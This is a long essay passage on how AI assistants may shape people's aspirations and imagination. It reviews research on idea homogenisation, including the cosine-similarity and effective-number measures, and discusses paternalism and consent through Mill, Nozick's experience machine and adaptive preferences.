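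In a 2004 essay, the anthropologist Arjun Appadurai argued that societies distribute the "capacity to aspire" unequally. He compared this capacity to finding one's way with a map. Well-off people have often gone from a small wish to a large goal, and have watched their friends do the same, so their maps show more paths. Poor people have wishes too, but have had fewer chances to explore. He described groups of slum dwellers in Mumbai who designed model houses and exhibited them to officials, which led to better designs and gave them practice in planning and bargaining. An AI assistant could show a poor family many of the paths that rich families know, but it would help them less if they only followed its directions, because they would not get that practice.

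Evidence from India supports part of this account. In West Bengal, the law reserved the post of village council leader for women in randomly chosen villages. Lori Beaman and colleagues (2012) found that parents usually had higher ambitions for their sons than for their daughters. Where a woman had held the post for two terms, this gap was about a quarter smaller, and the gap between teenage boys' and girls' own ambitions was about a third smaller. So what people see around them can change what they hope for. But these women also held power in the village, so a picture on a screen may have much less effect.

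The philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis applied a related idea to whole societies in *The Imaginary Institution of Society* (1975). He argued that all societies create their own institutions, but most attribute them to gods, ancestors or the laws of history. He called a society autonomous when its members recognize that they created its institutions and can change them, and can imagine others. Athenian decrees, for instance, began by stating that the council and the people had thought the measure good.

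Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, suggests that AI companies may encourage the opposite attitude. He compared two 2024 essays, one by Sam Altman of OpenAI and one by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, about the benefits of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do). He argues that both present its arrival as the next step in history and their own firms as indispensable. He also argues that both omit, rather than argue against, futures in which other institutions lead the work or it goes at a different pace. Castoriadis would have recognised this way of presenting a human decision as a law of history. But two essays are a small sample, and Barkett studied how they were written rather than how readers interpreted them.

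### How shared images select possibilities

Fazelpour and Magnani (2025), in *Aspirational Affordances of AI*, try to explain how AI could affect what people imagine for themselves. They start from the psychologist James Gibson's term "affordance", which means an action that a person's surroundings make possible. An affordance depends on the person as well as the object. A staircase, for example, affords climbing to someone who can walk, but not to someone in a wheelchair.

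A person could in principle imagine countless futures, but in practice she considers only a few. Fazelpour and Magnani think the concepts, images and stories she shares with others help select these few, because what she has often seen comes to mind easily and so seems more likely. A 1978 paper they cite provides some evidence for this. In it, John Carroll reported that people who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 presidential election thought his victory more likely than did people who had imagined Gerald Ford winning. They add that shared images also give her comparisons, which make her present life look better or worse.

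She may still not respond. She has to notice the possibility, and then her money, friends and convictions affect whether she pursues it. A college advertisement may show an attractive career to a girl whose family can't manage without her wages. Fazelpour and Magnani include this step to avoid suggesting that pictures determine what people want. Because of this step, researchers can't measure the effect of AI on aspirations by counting the images it produces, and have to study the people who see them.

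### Why AI might matter more than films

Films, novels and advertisements have always influenced aspirations. Fazelpour and Magnani give three reasons for worrying about AI in particular.

They think its influence is potentially stronger but less public. A chatbot adapts to the person using it, who may treat it as a coach or a friend. Its conversations are also private, so other people can't challenge what it suggests, which also worried Koralus. Some experiments support the claim about strength. Maurice Jakesch and his colleagues (2023) had people write about whether social media is good for society, using an AI writing assistant that favoured one side. The participants' own opinions moved towards that side. But these were opinions about a public issue, and an aspiration held since childhood may be much harder to change.

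They also call the influence "ecological". Screenwriters, advertisers and game designers now use AI, so it can affect the images that reach people who never open a chatbot. Viewers usually can't tell which ideas came from AI. A tool that gives each writer more ideas might also make writers' ideas more alike.

Their remaining reason is that a few companies control the main systems. If one film presents an odd ideal of success, other films offer different ones, but a quirk in a widely used AI model may recur in millions of conversations. Fazelpour and Magnani don't think open models or personalisation will solve this, because a few firms still have most of the computing power and data, and personalised answers come from the same underlying model. They may be concluding this too quickly, since two users of one model can get very different suggestions if they ask different questions. Having few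 suppliers therefore doesn't by itself mean having few ideas, and researchers can measure how much variety survives.

### The schoolgirls of 2040

Fazelpour and Magnani call it an "aspirational harm" when AI distorts or reduces the shared ideas and images that people need in order to imagine possibilities that matter to them. This differs from insulting a group or denying it jobs. Suppose AI stories keep showing women, but not men, as warm and caring. The picture is flattering and may match the statistics, but a girl who sees little else has fewer ideas and images to draw on when she imagines what she might become.

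One of their three case studies concerns Iran. In 2022, schoolgirls there joined the "Woman, Life, Freedom" protests against the compulsory hijab and other restrictions. Fazelpour and Magnani asked DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, for pictures of Iranian girls in front of their school in 2040. The system first expanded this request into a longer description, which in one case included self-cleaning uniforms, hijabs with interactive displays, and drones that deliver books. The pictures were full of new technology, but the social rules that the protesters had opposed were still in force.

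Fazelpour and Magnani do not claim to know why. The training data may have contained few pictures of a different Iran, or OpenAI's safeguards may have treated new gadgets as less controversial than political change. They call the test informal, and it covered only one system and a few versions of one request. The request also mentioned only girls, so we can't infer from the absence of boys whether the imagined schools were segregated. A picture of bareheaded girls would also have been a political prediction.

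The example still shows how an abstract question can become a definite picture through decisions the user never made. She could have asked for a school where no girl had to cover her hair, but only if she had already thought of it. The protesters had already thought of it, so the pictures could not have taken the idea away from them. Any harm was more likely to affect someone who had not yet thought of such a future or had begun to lose hope of it. The case study did not test how anyone responded to the pictures.

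### A mirror of the past

In *The AI Mirror* (2024), the philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that today's AI systems are more like mirrors than minds, because they reflect patterns learned from what people have already written and recorded. The reflection is distorted, since some groups have left far more records than others. Vallor fears that people will consult these systems about what to do next. She thinks people have to keep deciding what to make of themselves, and that problems such as climate change require them to live in new ways. A system that extends old patterns may make those patterns look like the only ones possible.

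One reply is that grandparents and libraries also draw only on the past, and that people have always made new ideas out of old ones. The record of the past includes hermits, nomads and failed communes, so it is far more varied than anyone's own experience. Some AI also goes beyond human examples, as when superhuman Go programs found moves that professionals had not considered. But new moves in Go can be tested because the rules determine who wins. There is no such test for a new way of living, so there is less to guide an AI beyond what people have already approved of. Vallor's argument therefore has more force for questions about how to live than for games.

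In an essay for Social Europe (2026), the economist Dani Rodrik writes that he had hoped people would do the imagining while AI carried out their ideas. But whenever he asked his chatbot a question, it also suggested what else to look into and another way to frame the problem, and drew comparisons with his other projects. He found these insights valuable. He would like to think he would have reached them himself in time, but the chatbot kept offering them before he had.

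Rodrik then gave it an invented crisis, a shortage of home care workers in the United States in 2027. It produced detailed proposals, including federal grants and a visa programme for carers, and added a political strategy he had not requested. When he told it to ignore political realities, it suggested drafting young people into a National Care Corps and turning empty offices and shopping centres into "care districts".

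This is one man's account, and it doesn't show that he now has fewer ideas. But it suggests that people can lose practical imagination without running short of possibilities. Rodrik's chatbot gave him plenty, but so early that he had less reason to look for his own. After decades of work, he can at least recognise a framing he would probably have found himself, which a student who has had such a chatbot since her first essay can't do.

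### Possibilities that people could not see

Rodrik's experiment also supports the opposite view, because the chatbot readily went beyond current politics when he asked. AI can show people ways of living that they don't see around them. A girl in a village where every woman marries at eighteen can ask how women elsewhere support themselves. A fifty-year-old miner who has never met anyone who changed careers can ask what other miners did when their pits closed. A fair comparison is with what these people would have seen without AI, which may be three television channels and the opinions of their relatives. Angela, one of the daily users whom Beacock and colleagues interviewed, credited her chatbot with helping her leave her partner, so it is hard to believe that it narrowed her options.

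Fazelpour and Magnani accept that AI can widen people's horizons, but they focus on the harms. They count the privacy of conversations with AI as a reason for concern, yet some of these benefits may depend on it. For example, a gay teenager in a strict religious town may be safe asking a chatbot about his future only because his neighbours can't hear the conversation.

This reply seems right about people whose surroundings offer them little, and it is a good reason not to keep AI away from them. But the Iranian pictures and Rodrik's essay both suggest that AI often stays close to the familiar unless someone asks it not to. People who already suspect they are missing something know to ask, but those who know of the fewest alternatives may not. They could therefore gain the least unless the assistant offers unfamiliar possibilities unprompted. Even then, a person who hears about a possibility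 still has to picture herself in it.

### When Mara asks what to want

Mara's assistant predicts what will suit her from what has suited her before, so Vallor's mirror reflects her own past as well as other people's. If she has been happiest in quiet offices with clear tasks, it may well recommend a better office, and we have assumed that its prediction will usually be correct. But even when it is right about the aim it proposes, she learns nothing about the lives it never mentions. After five years, its suggestions have also partly shaped the preferences it learns from.

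The same assistant could instead enlarge Mara's practical imagination. It could describe a year in the life of a ferry pilot, a midwife and a woman who restores old orchards, using their own accounts so that Mara didn't have to guess what those lives are like. She could spend a week rehearsing each one, notice where she kept stopping, and perhaps come up with a fourth that the assistant had not suggested. Asking "What have I never considered?" rather than "What should I aim for?" would help, because it invites many answers and leaves her to compare them.

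Suppose a friend proposes to Mara that they open a bakery together in another country. Mara may have good reasons to refuse. If she can picture starting work at four in the morning and quarrelling about money before she refuses, she still has the ability Dewey described, wherever most of her other ideas come from. But if the proposal means as little to her as Kuno's talk of a way of his own first meant to his mother, she will turn it down without considering it, or ask the assistant what to say.

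## Diversity of ideas: whether AI narrows what people come up with

Homogenisation is a fall in the variety of ideas or works across a group of people. It can happen without anyone in the group becoming less imaginative. If every couple in a town asks the same chatbot for an unusual first dance, each may get one they would never have thought of, but they may all get the same dance.

Most experiments test whether people's work becomes more alike while they use AI. For agency, it matters more whether they still have a narrower range of ideas after they stop using it.

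### A hundred writers and ten premises

Suppose 100 people each write a story, independently picking one of 100 possible premises at random. The chance that all of them miss a particular premise is (99/100)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. On average, about 37 premises go unused and the group produces about 63 different ones. Now suppose all 100 writers instead take their premises from an assistant that always suggests the same ten. They can't produce more than ten different premises, however many people write.

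Each writer may still be better off with the assistant. If it suggests the ten best premises, everyone starts from one of those, whereas a premise picked at random would rank about fiftieth on average. A writer who could think of only three premises also has more to choose from. Each writer sees her own story improve, but only someone who reads all 100 stories will notice the repetition. She also has little reason to give up the assistant, because her story would probably get worse and the group would gain at most one premise.

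Real people don't pick at random, though. If most of them would have written about first love or a dead grandparent, their total without the assistant would be far below 63, and the assistant might even raise it. So we can't tell whether AI has narrowed a group's ideas without knowing what similar people produce without it.

### How researchers measure variety

One method uses embeddings. A computer model turns each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. Researchers then compare two texts, A and B, by their cosine similarity:

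cos(A, B) = A · B / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

The similarity is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, the lists (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a similarity of 0.6. To score a whole group, researchers average the similarity of every pair of texts, or compare each text with the average of the others.

Another method is to sort the texts by idea and count the ideas. A simple count gives common and rare ideas equal weight, so some researchers calculate an "effective number" of ideas, e^H, where H = −Σ p ln p and p is each idea's share of the total. If 100 stories are split evenly among ten premises, the effective number is ten. If 91 of the stories share one premise and the other nine each have their own, the simple count is still ten, but the effective number is only about 1.6.

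Both methods can mislead. Embeddings reflect wording and format as well as ideas, so descriptions of two very different holidays may look alike if both read like a brochure. Counts depend on how finely someone divides the ideas, such as whether they treat "time is a river" and "time is a stream" as one metaphor or two.

### Better work that is more alike

Doshi and Hauser (2024) reported the best-known early experiment in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered AI.

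Readers rated stories from writers offered five AI ideas 8.1 per cent higher for novelty than unaided stories, and 9 per cent higher for usefulness, which included how well a story suited its audience and how likely it was to become a book. Writers who scored lowest on a short word test of creativity gained most, while those who scored highest gained almost nothing. But the stories within each AI group were more similar to one another than the unaided stories were. On a scale of 0 to 100, similarity was 0.87 points higher for writers offered one idea and 0.72 points higher for those offered five. The similarity scores of unaided stories spanned only 8.1 points, and the increases were about a tenth of that range, which is a real but modest narrowing.

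Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch reported a more striking result in *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (2025). They reanalysed experiments by Lee and Chung in which people thought of gifts, toys and new uses for household items, with or without ChatGPT. In one task, people invented a toy using a brick and a fan. According to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*, 94 per cent of ChatGPT users' ideas shared concepts with others, and HR Dive reports that nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". The ideas of people working without AI were all distinct.

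The 94 per cent would mean little without that comparison, because even in the random-premises example about 63 per cent of the writers would share a premise with somebody else. The toy task also gave the most striking result of several tasks. Each person in it submitted just one idea, whereas Doshi and Hauser's writers had eight sentences in which to depart from the suggestion. Still, HR Dive reports that ChatGPT users produced a narrower set of ideas across five experiments.

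AI can also make one group's work more like another's. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and to email their boss to request leave. About half received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. Indians' writing moved more towards Americans' unaided style than Americans' writing did towards Indians', though both shifts were small.

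The model's first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi, and for a festival it was always Christmas. Indians who wrote about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps, while those who used AI tended to write about sweets, gifts and family gatherings. A simple program that guessed whether an Indian or an American had written an email was right 82.9 per cent of the time for emails written without AI, but only 60 per cent for those written with it.

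The statistical tests treated thousands of pairs of texts as separate observations, although only 118 people had written them, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The AI's suggestions also supplied about half the text in the Indian participants' AI-assisted essays. The study is good evidence that such suggestions change what people submit, but it can't show that people who accepted a suggestion had forgotten what they would otherwise have written.

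### Whether different models offer different ideas

People might get more varied ideas by using several AI assistants, but only if the assistants differ. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 AI models on open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a metaphor. They reported detailed results for 25 of them, with 50 answers from each model to each of 100 requests. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. For example, most of the models' metaphors about time compared it to a river, and a smaller group to a weaver.

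In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) challenged this interpretation. Jiang and colleagues had compared these scores with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is very low. Schaeffer and colleagues instead measured pairs of answers that gave different ideas for the same request, and found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Two answers can therefore score above 0.7 even when one compares time to a river and the other to a thief. Still, Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as these pairs did.

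The critics also found many rarer metaphors for time, though the river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the answers they collected from 15 newer models. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested.

Their most important objection is that nobody had asked people for metaphors about time. The river is an ancient human image, so people might choose it nearly as often as models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that AI had written most of them. In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues say that their comparison gives only a sense of scale and is not a matched baseline. So there is good evidence that different models often give similar answers, but this study does not show that models' answers are more alike than people's.

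Newer models from different companies may be giving more similar answers. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 and measured the distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between answers from different companies' models. For unusual uses of everyday objects, the average distance fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. For more varied requests, it fell less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The analysis is preliminary and used only one answer from each model to each request. For the object task, it compared whole lists rather than individual uses, so some of the change could come from similarities in how the models laid out their lists.

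### Prompts, timing and other ways to keep variety

In an article for Knowledge at Wharton, Terwiesch recommends varying the wording of requests, and Meincke suggests trying five models and starting with people's own ideas. Jiang and colleagues' results cast some doubt on using several models, but experiments support the other advice.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording a request made models' ideas somewhat more varied. With the most effective wordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent. When models were told to write as a poet known for startling images, the effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, a change too small to rule out chance.

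*Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) reports that people's ideas stay more varied when they work with a range of AI personas. But giving a model a persona doesn't always make its own ideas as varied as people's. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), people's product ideas had an average similarity of 0.609, compared with 0.738 for a model's ideas under one prompt with an expert persona and 0.817 under another with a random persona.

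When people use AI seems to matter more. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), a preregistered study of metaphors, found that people's work became more alike when AI supplied the ideas. It found no clear loss of variety when people had their own ideas and used AI only to refine them. This fits the premise example, since an assistant that corrects spelling after 100 people have chosen their premises leaves all 63 premises in place.

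Seeing AI's ideas doesn't always make people's ideas more alike, either. In an experiment with more than 800 people from over 40 countries, participants read ideas from ChatGPT or from earlier participants, then wrote one of their own. Heavy exposure to AI ideas made the group's ideas more varied, though individual ideas were no more creative. Participants had to write their own ideas, which may have left more room for variety than when a chatbot offers to complete the task.

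Even when texts become more alike, the ideas in them may not. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) analysed code that people submitted to competitions before and after ChatGPT appeared. The programs became more alike in style, and many more used the number 42 where any number would do, but the study found no comparable narrowing in the strategies they used. Indians and Americans writing emails to ask for leave may likewise have come to sound alike while still wanting it for different reasons.

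### New moves in Go and familiar openings in chess

The most encouraging evidence comes from Shin and colleagues' study of professional Go players, which used a superhuman Go program to estimate the quality of more than 5.8 million moves played from 1950 to 2021. After such programs appeared, players improved. They also more often made moves that nobody had played in the same situation before, and these new moves were better than earlier novelties had been.

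The players made these moves without help from a program during the game, so AI can leave experts with new ideas that they can use on their own. But Go professionals study for years, and their new moves are easy to test. The study was also observational, so other changes in how professionals trained may have contributed.

Feedback from AI seems to improve people's chess but make their openings more alike. Riedl and Bogert (2024) found both effects in a study of 52,000 online players, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025).

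The two findings are compatible because Shin and colleagues compared moves with those in earlier games, while Riedl and Bogert compared players with one another. If a program discovers a strong opening and every player adopts it, they all play something new, but they differ less from one another. Similarly, a society could replace an old custom with a better one without increasing the variety of ways people live.

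### After the AI is gone

If people's ideas become varied again as soon as they stop using AI, they were only borrowing its suggestions. Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* by giving 460 people two minutes per object to list creative uses for objects such as a tyre or a shoe. For the first three objects, one group worked alone, another saw seven of the AI's ideas, and a third saw seven strategies for thinking of ideas. Everyone then played a computer game for a minute and listed uses for a new object without help.

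People who had seen the AI's ideas did about as well in this last round as the group without AI, and their ideas were not significantly more alike. They had not copied much in earlier rounds, since they submitted fewer ideas than the AI had shown them. People who had seen strategies were less original in the last round than the group without AI, and their ideas were more alike.

A second experiment, with 640 people, used puzzles in which one word links three others (as "book" links "shelf", "log" and "worm"). People who had received AI guidance later solved about 10.6 percentage points fewer of the puzzles on their own than those who had received no help.

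Surprisingly, coaching did more harm than ready-made ideas, perhaps because people kept applying the same few strategies to each new object, which made their answers alike. This is a concern for Koralus's proposal that assistants should ask questions instead of giving answers, because a shared way of thinking can also narrow people's ideas. But Kumar and colleagues' coach gave people a list rather than holding a conversation that followed each person's thoughts. The experiment also lasted only about 12 minutes, so its effects may have worn off within hours.

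In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) ran a longer study, in which 61 students did two creative tasks a day for a week. Everyone worked without AI on the first and last days. On the five days between, 31 used ChatGPT and 30 did not. A month after the experiment began, they all listed uses for a sponge, again without AI.

While they had ChatGPT, its users generally produced more novel and useful ideas than the others. Most of this advantage disappeared on the seventh day, but their ideas remained more alike than the other group's. On the first day, the average similarity between ideas had been almost the same in both groups, at 0.35 for the future ChatGPT users and 0.36 for the others. In the sponge task, it was 0.39 for the ChatGPT users and 0.33 for the others.

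This is the most direct evidence that narrowing can outlast the use of AI, but it isn't strong. The groups were small, and the final result depends on one household object. The last task was part of a follow-up survey, so it is harder to be sure that nobody used a chatbot. The paper is also inconsistent about that task. Its text reports no significant difference in novelty, but one of its tables shows former ChatGPT users ahead. Embeddings also can't show whether these students had fewer ideas or had only picked up a similar way of phrasing them.

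Few other studies could settle the matter. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) found 584 empirical papers on such effects, but only 21 were about AI, and those relied heavily on self-reports. *The Generative Capacity Erosion Hypothesis* (Gupta and Shabista, 2026) proposes that relying on AI weakens people's ability to form ideas, but this is still a hypothesis.

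When the Pew Research Center surveyed about 5,000 American adults in June 2025, 53 per cent expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively and 16 per cent expected it to make them better. These answers show what people fear, but people are not well placed to judge AI's effect on creativity. Doshi and Hauser's writers rated their own stories about the same whether or not they had been offered AI, although readers saw a difference. People also can't judge the variety of a group's ideas from their own work alone.

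### From similar work to narrower imagination

People who use AI may produce similar work because they stop thinking of alternatives, or because they think of several and prefer the AI's suggestion. Someone who names her toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle" may have had three other names in mind. The experiments are fairly good evidence that AI often makes work more alike, especially when it supplies the starting idea, but much weaker evidence that it leaves people with fewer ideas of their own.

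These studies provide even less evidence about practical imagination. Thinking of six uses for a sponge is very different from picturing oneself leaving a marriage or moving to a farm, and a person may be good at one and bad at the other. In a better test, researchers would ask people who had spent a year with a career-planning assistant, and similar people who had not, to describe, without using AI, several lives they could see themselves leading. The researchers would count how many lives each person described, ask how seriously they had considered each one, and measure how much the descriptions differed within each group.

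Those results could easily diverge. If assistants like Mara's recommended a different aim for the next decade to each of a million people, and everyone accepted, the group's aims would vary widely even though none of its members might have imagined anything. If all million instead chose to become nurses after each had pictured a dozen other lives, they would be using their imaginations well despite making the same choice. So checking whether Mara's aim is unusual can't tell us whether her imagination has weakened.

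Sameness could still harm Mara's imagination later, because the lives people see around them affect what they hope for, as the evidence from village councils in West Bengal suggests. If her neighbours all took similar advice from AI assistants, she would see fewer unfamiliar ways of living, and so would anyone in the town who had never used an assistant.

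## Consent: losses that people choose and do not notice

Mara chose every step, is content with the result and can stop whenever she likes. If she says she has lost nothing that matters to her, it is hard to see who else is entitled to disagree.

This is the best objection to the claim that she is worse off. It is strong partly because Mara knows her own wants and moods far better than her critics do. In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill wrote that a person's voluntary choice is evidence that what he chooses is desirable to him, or at least endurable. The objection also appeals to respect, since her life is hers to run even if others know better. Husbands and colonial governors have done great harm by managing other people's lives for those people's own good. Mill held that society may use power over a person against his will only to prevent harm to others. He added, in a line that *Mill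 versus Paternalism* quotes and defends, that the person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines paternalism as interfering with someone against her will on the grounds that this will benefit or protect her. By that definition, a friend could tell Mara that she had lost something without being paternalistic, though disabling her assistant would be. A doctor may tell a smoker that his lungs are getting worse without having any right to take his cigarettes. So the dangers of paternalism are a good reason to leave Mara's assistant alone, but they don't show that she has lost nothing.

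Mill also opposed milder measures. He thought that taxing alcohol only to make it harder to get differed from prohibition merely in degree, and that limiting the number of beer-houses for the same purpose treated workers as children. He would probably have objected in the same way to a law limiting how often adults could consult an assistant. But he called alcohol sellers' interest in promoting drunkenness "a real evil" that justified restricting them. The same reasoning could justify regulating a company that profits from overuse, though not an assistant like Mara's.

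### Arguments against paternalism when the machine knows best

*Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) describes the arguments that paternalism does more harm than good in the long run and that it violates a right to autonomy whatever its results. It also distinguishes "hard" paternalism from "soft" paternalism, which allows interference only when a person's choice was not substantially voluntary. Gerald Dworkin argued against Mill that interference for people's own good can be justified in a significant range of cases. The legal scholar Thaddeus Pope defends hard paternalism under seven conditions. He lists among the strongest objections to it that people are the best judges of their own interests and that making choices helps them develop.

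Neither argument does much to show that Mara has lost nothing. If the assistant predicts what will suit her better than she can, she is no longer the best judge of that. And anyone who says we must not decide for Mara because she needs practice at deciding must admit that she now gets less of it. The right to autonomy is a better defence because it doesn't depend on how well she chooses, but it protects her only from interference.

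### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick devised the best-known test of whether contentment is enough. In his 1989 version, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, a machine can give people any experience they want, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves them back. People with little imagination can pick from a library of suggestions. Once inside, users forget they chose to enter, so everything seems real. Nozick asked whether we would enter it for the rest of our lives.

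Most people refuse. In a study by the philosopher Dan Weijers, 84 per cent were against plugging into an earlier version of the machine, and a study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found 71 per cent against a shorter version. Many philosophers took such refusals as proof that people's lives can go better or worse in ways they don't feel. If so, Mara could have lost something even though she is content.

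But the refusals are weaker evidence than they seem, because about a third of the people who refused in Weijers's study had ignored the rules of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. Readers may likewise pity Mara because they suspect that her assistant secretly serves its maker, which the example rules out.

Another explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, illustrates it with students who were randomly given a mug or a chocolate bar and could then swap. Only about 10 per cent did. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested whether this bias affects answers to Nozick's question by asking people to imagine that they had been living in a machine all along and could now leave it. Nearly everyone chose to stay when their real life was in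 a maximum-security prison, but they were evenly divided when it was that of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's figure of 13 per cent choosing reality seems to come from the prison version.

De Brigard's samples were small, but Weijers later got a similar result by asking what a stranger should do if she had already spent half her life in the machine. Fifty-five per cent chose the machine for her. De Brigard (2025) argues in *Reality Doesn’t Matter* that status quo bias and risk aversion may explain the original refusals. These studies show that Nozick's example can't refute the view that only feelings matter as easily as philosophers once thought, but they don't show that the view is true.

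Status quo bias also weakens Mara's defence. If people cling to the life they are used to, her wish in the fifth year to keep the assistant may partly be attachment to a familiar routine. Anyone who discounts people's refusal to enter the machine because of this bias has the same reason to discount the contentment of people already inside it.

Mara's case differs from the experience machine because her job and her friends are real. Her assistant is closer to the "result machine" that Nozick also imagined in his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, which would produce in the real world any result a person would have produced herself. He was most disturbed that such machines would live people's lives for them. Mara's condolence letter really reached the family, but she had little part in writing it. We can't learn whether that matters from people's views about a machine full of illusions.

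### Selling oneself into slavery

Mill opposed nearly all interference in people's own affairs, but he thought the law was right not to enforce a contract in which someone sold himself as a slave. He reasoned that we leave people's choices alone out of respect for their liberty, and this choice ends the person's liberty for good. After the sale, the person's staying no longer suggests that he wants to stay, because he can't leave.

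Mara has made no such contract and could switch the assistant off tonight. By Mill's reasoning, every day she keeps it on is some evidence that it suits her. But that evidence weakens as she becomes less able to do without the assistant. A court can void the contract in which a slave gives up his future choices, but if Mara's ability to choose otherwise fades over five years, there is no single transaction to undo.

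Mill thought his reasons applied far beyond slavery, but he accepted that ordinary life constantly requires people to agree to some limits on their freedom. He cited Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that agreements involving personal services should bind people only for a limited time. Mara could set a similar limit by having the assistant stop giving her career advice each January unless she asked it to resume. But she might renew the arrangement with little thought.

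### The contented slave

In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) imagines an AI that is much more intelligent than people and acts in their best interests, so that those who decide for themselves get worse results. He argues that people who let it decide would still suffer a harm "for which no reward can adequately compensate". His main example is the "happy slave". Defenders of slavery in the American South claimed that enslaved people were happy and that food and shelter made up for their lack of freedom. In reply, Krook quotes Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery and wrote that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy.

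Douglass's testimony shows that people who profited from slavery gave a false account of how the enslaved felt, but it doesn't support Krook's claim about compensation. To test whether happiness could make up for lost autonomy, we would need to consider someone who had lost her autonomy and really was happy. Krook says that nobody in captivity can be truly happy, so his example can't test this. Slavery also differs from Mara's case because slaveholders kept people captive by violence, and nobody is holding Mara captive. Freeing enslaved people ended an interference instead of imposing one.

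His claim is also too strong for less extreme cases. A nun who vows obedience gives up much of her say over her own life for something she values more, and it would be arrogant to tell her that nothing could make this worthwhile. But the example gives us good reason to distrust people who report that others are content when they profit from that contentment. An AI company that cites its users' satisfaction as proof that its product does them no harm deserves the same suspicion.

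### Amodei's "puppeted" people

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, described something close to Mara's case. He asked whether people could end up "puppeted" by an AI that watches everything they do and tells them exactly what to do and say. Their lives would be "good" but would lack "freedom or any pride of accomplishment". He listed this among the problems that ordinary business incentives and "nominally consensual transactions" could cause, even if AI neither attacked people nor helped governments to oppress them.

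He offers it as one of several illustrations, without estimating how likely it is or arguing that such a life would be bad. The AI in his example also watches people constantly, so readers may be objecting to the surveillance, which is absent from Mara's case. To prevent such outcomes, he wants AI to have users' long-term interests at heart "in a way thoughtful people would endorse". Mara's satisfaction would then no longer be the test of whether her assistant was good for her. Somebody would have to decide who counted as thoughtful, and an assistant that acted on those people's views against her wishes would be paternalistic.

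### The fox and the grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), used the story to explain adaptive preferences, which people form because their options are narrow. He thought such preferences were a problem for utilitarians who judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that standard, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, even though he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them. Elster thought the fox would have been better off with the grapes. If people's wants could adapt to anything, every policy would satisfy them, so their satisfaction wouldn't show which policy was best.

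According to *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Elster used the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that change through an unconscious process. Wanting something unattainable is painful, and the pain goes away if the want does. A footballer who knows he will never play for his country and deliberately takes up coaching is doing something different, because he can still admit he would have liked to play.

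Martha Nussbaum used the idea in her work on women in India. One of them, Vasanti, stayed for years in an abusive marriage. She eventually left and came to believe firmly that her bodily integrity mattered. Her stated preferences during the marriage may have been a poor guide to what was good for her. Nussbaum admits that setting aside women's preferences about their own lives can seem paternalistic. Part of her answer is that, as with imagination, governments should secure people's ability to choose without making them use it.

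Serene Khader thinks that discussions like these too easily portray women as victims. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* explains that she wants us to see oppressed people as agents who choose reasonably among the few options they have. Khader considers an adaptive preference a problem because it keeps someone from flourishing, not because the person is unable to judge. A woman who marries young because she would otherwise go hungry may understand her situation perfectly.

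Her warning applies to AI too. A man who confides in a chatbot because he can't afford a therapist may know exactly what he is missing. Telling him that he has lost the ability to judge would be insulting, and cheaper therapy would help him more.

### Whether Mara is like the fox

Early on, Mara still had a kitchen and knew how to cook, but she preferred to cook less. This differs from sour grapes, because the fox in the fable couldn't reach the grapes he dismissed. Losing interest in a chore when something else does it well is an ordinary change of taste. A man who moves next to a railway station may lose interest in driving in the same way.

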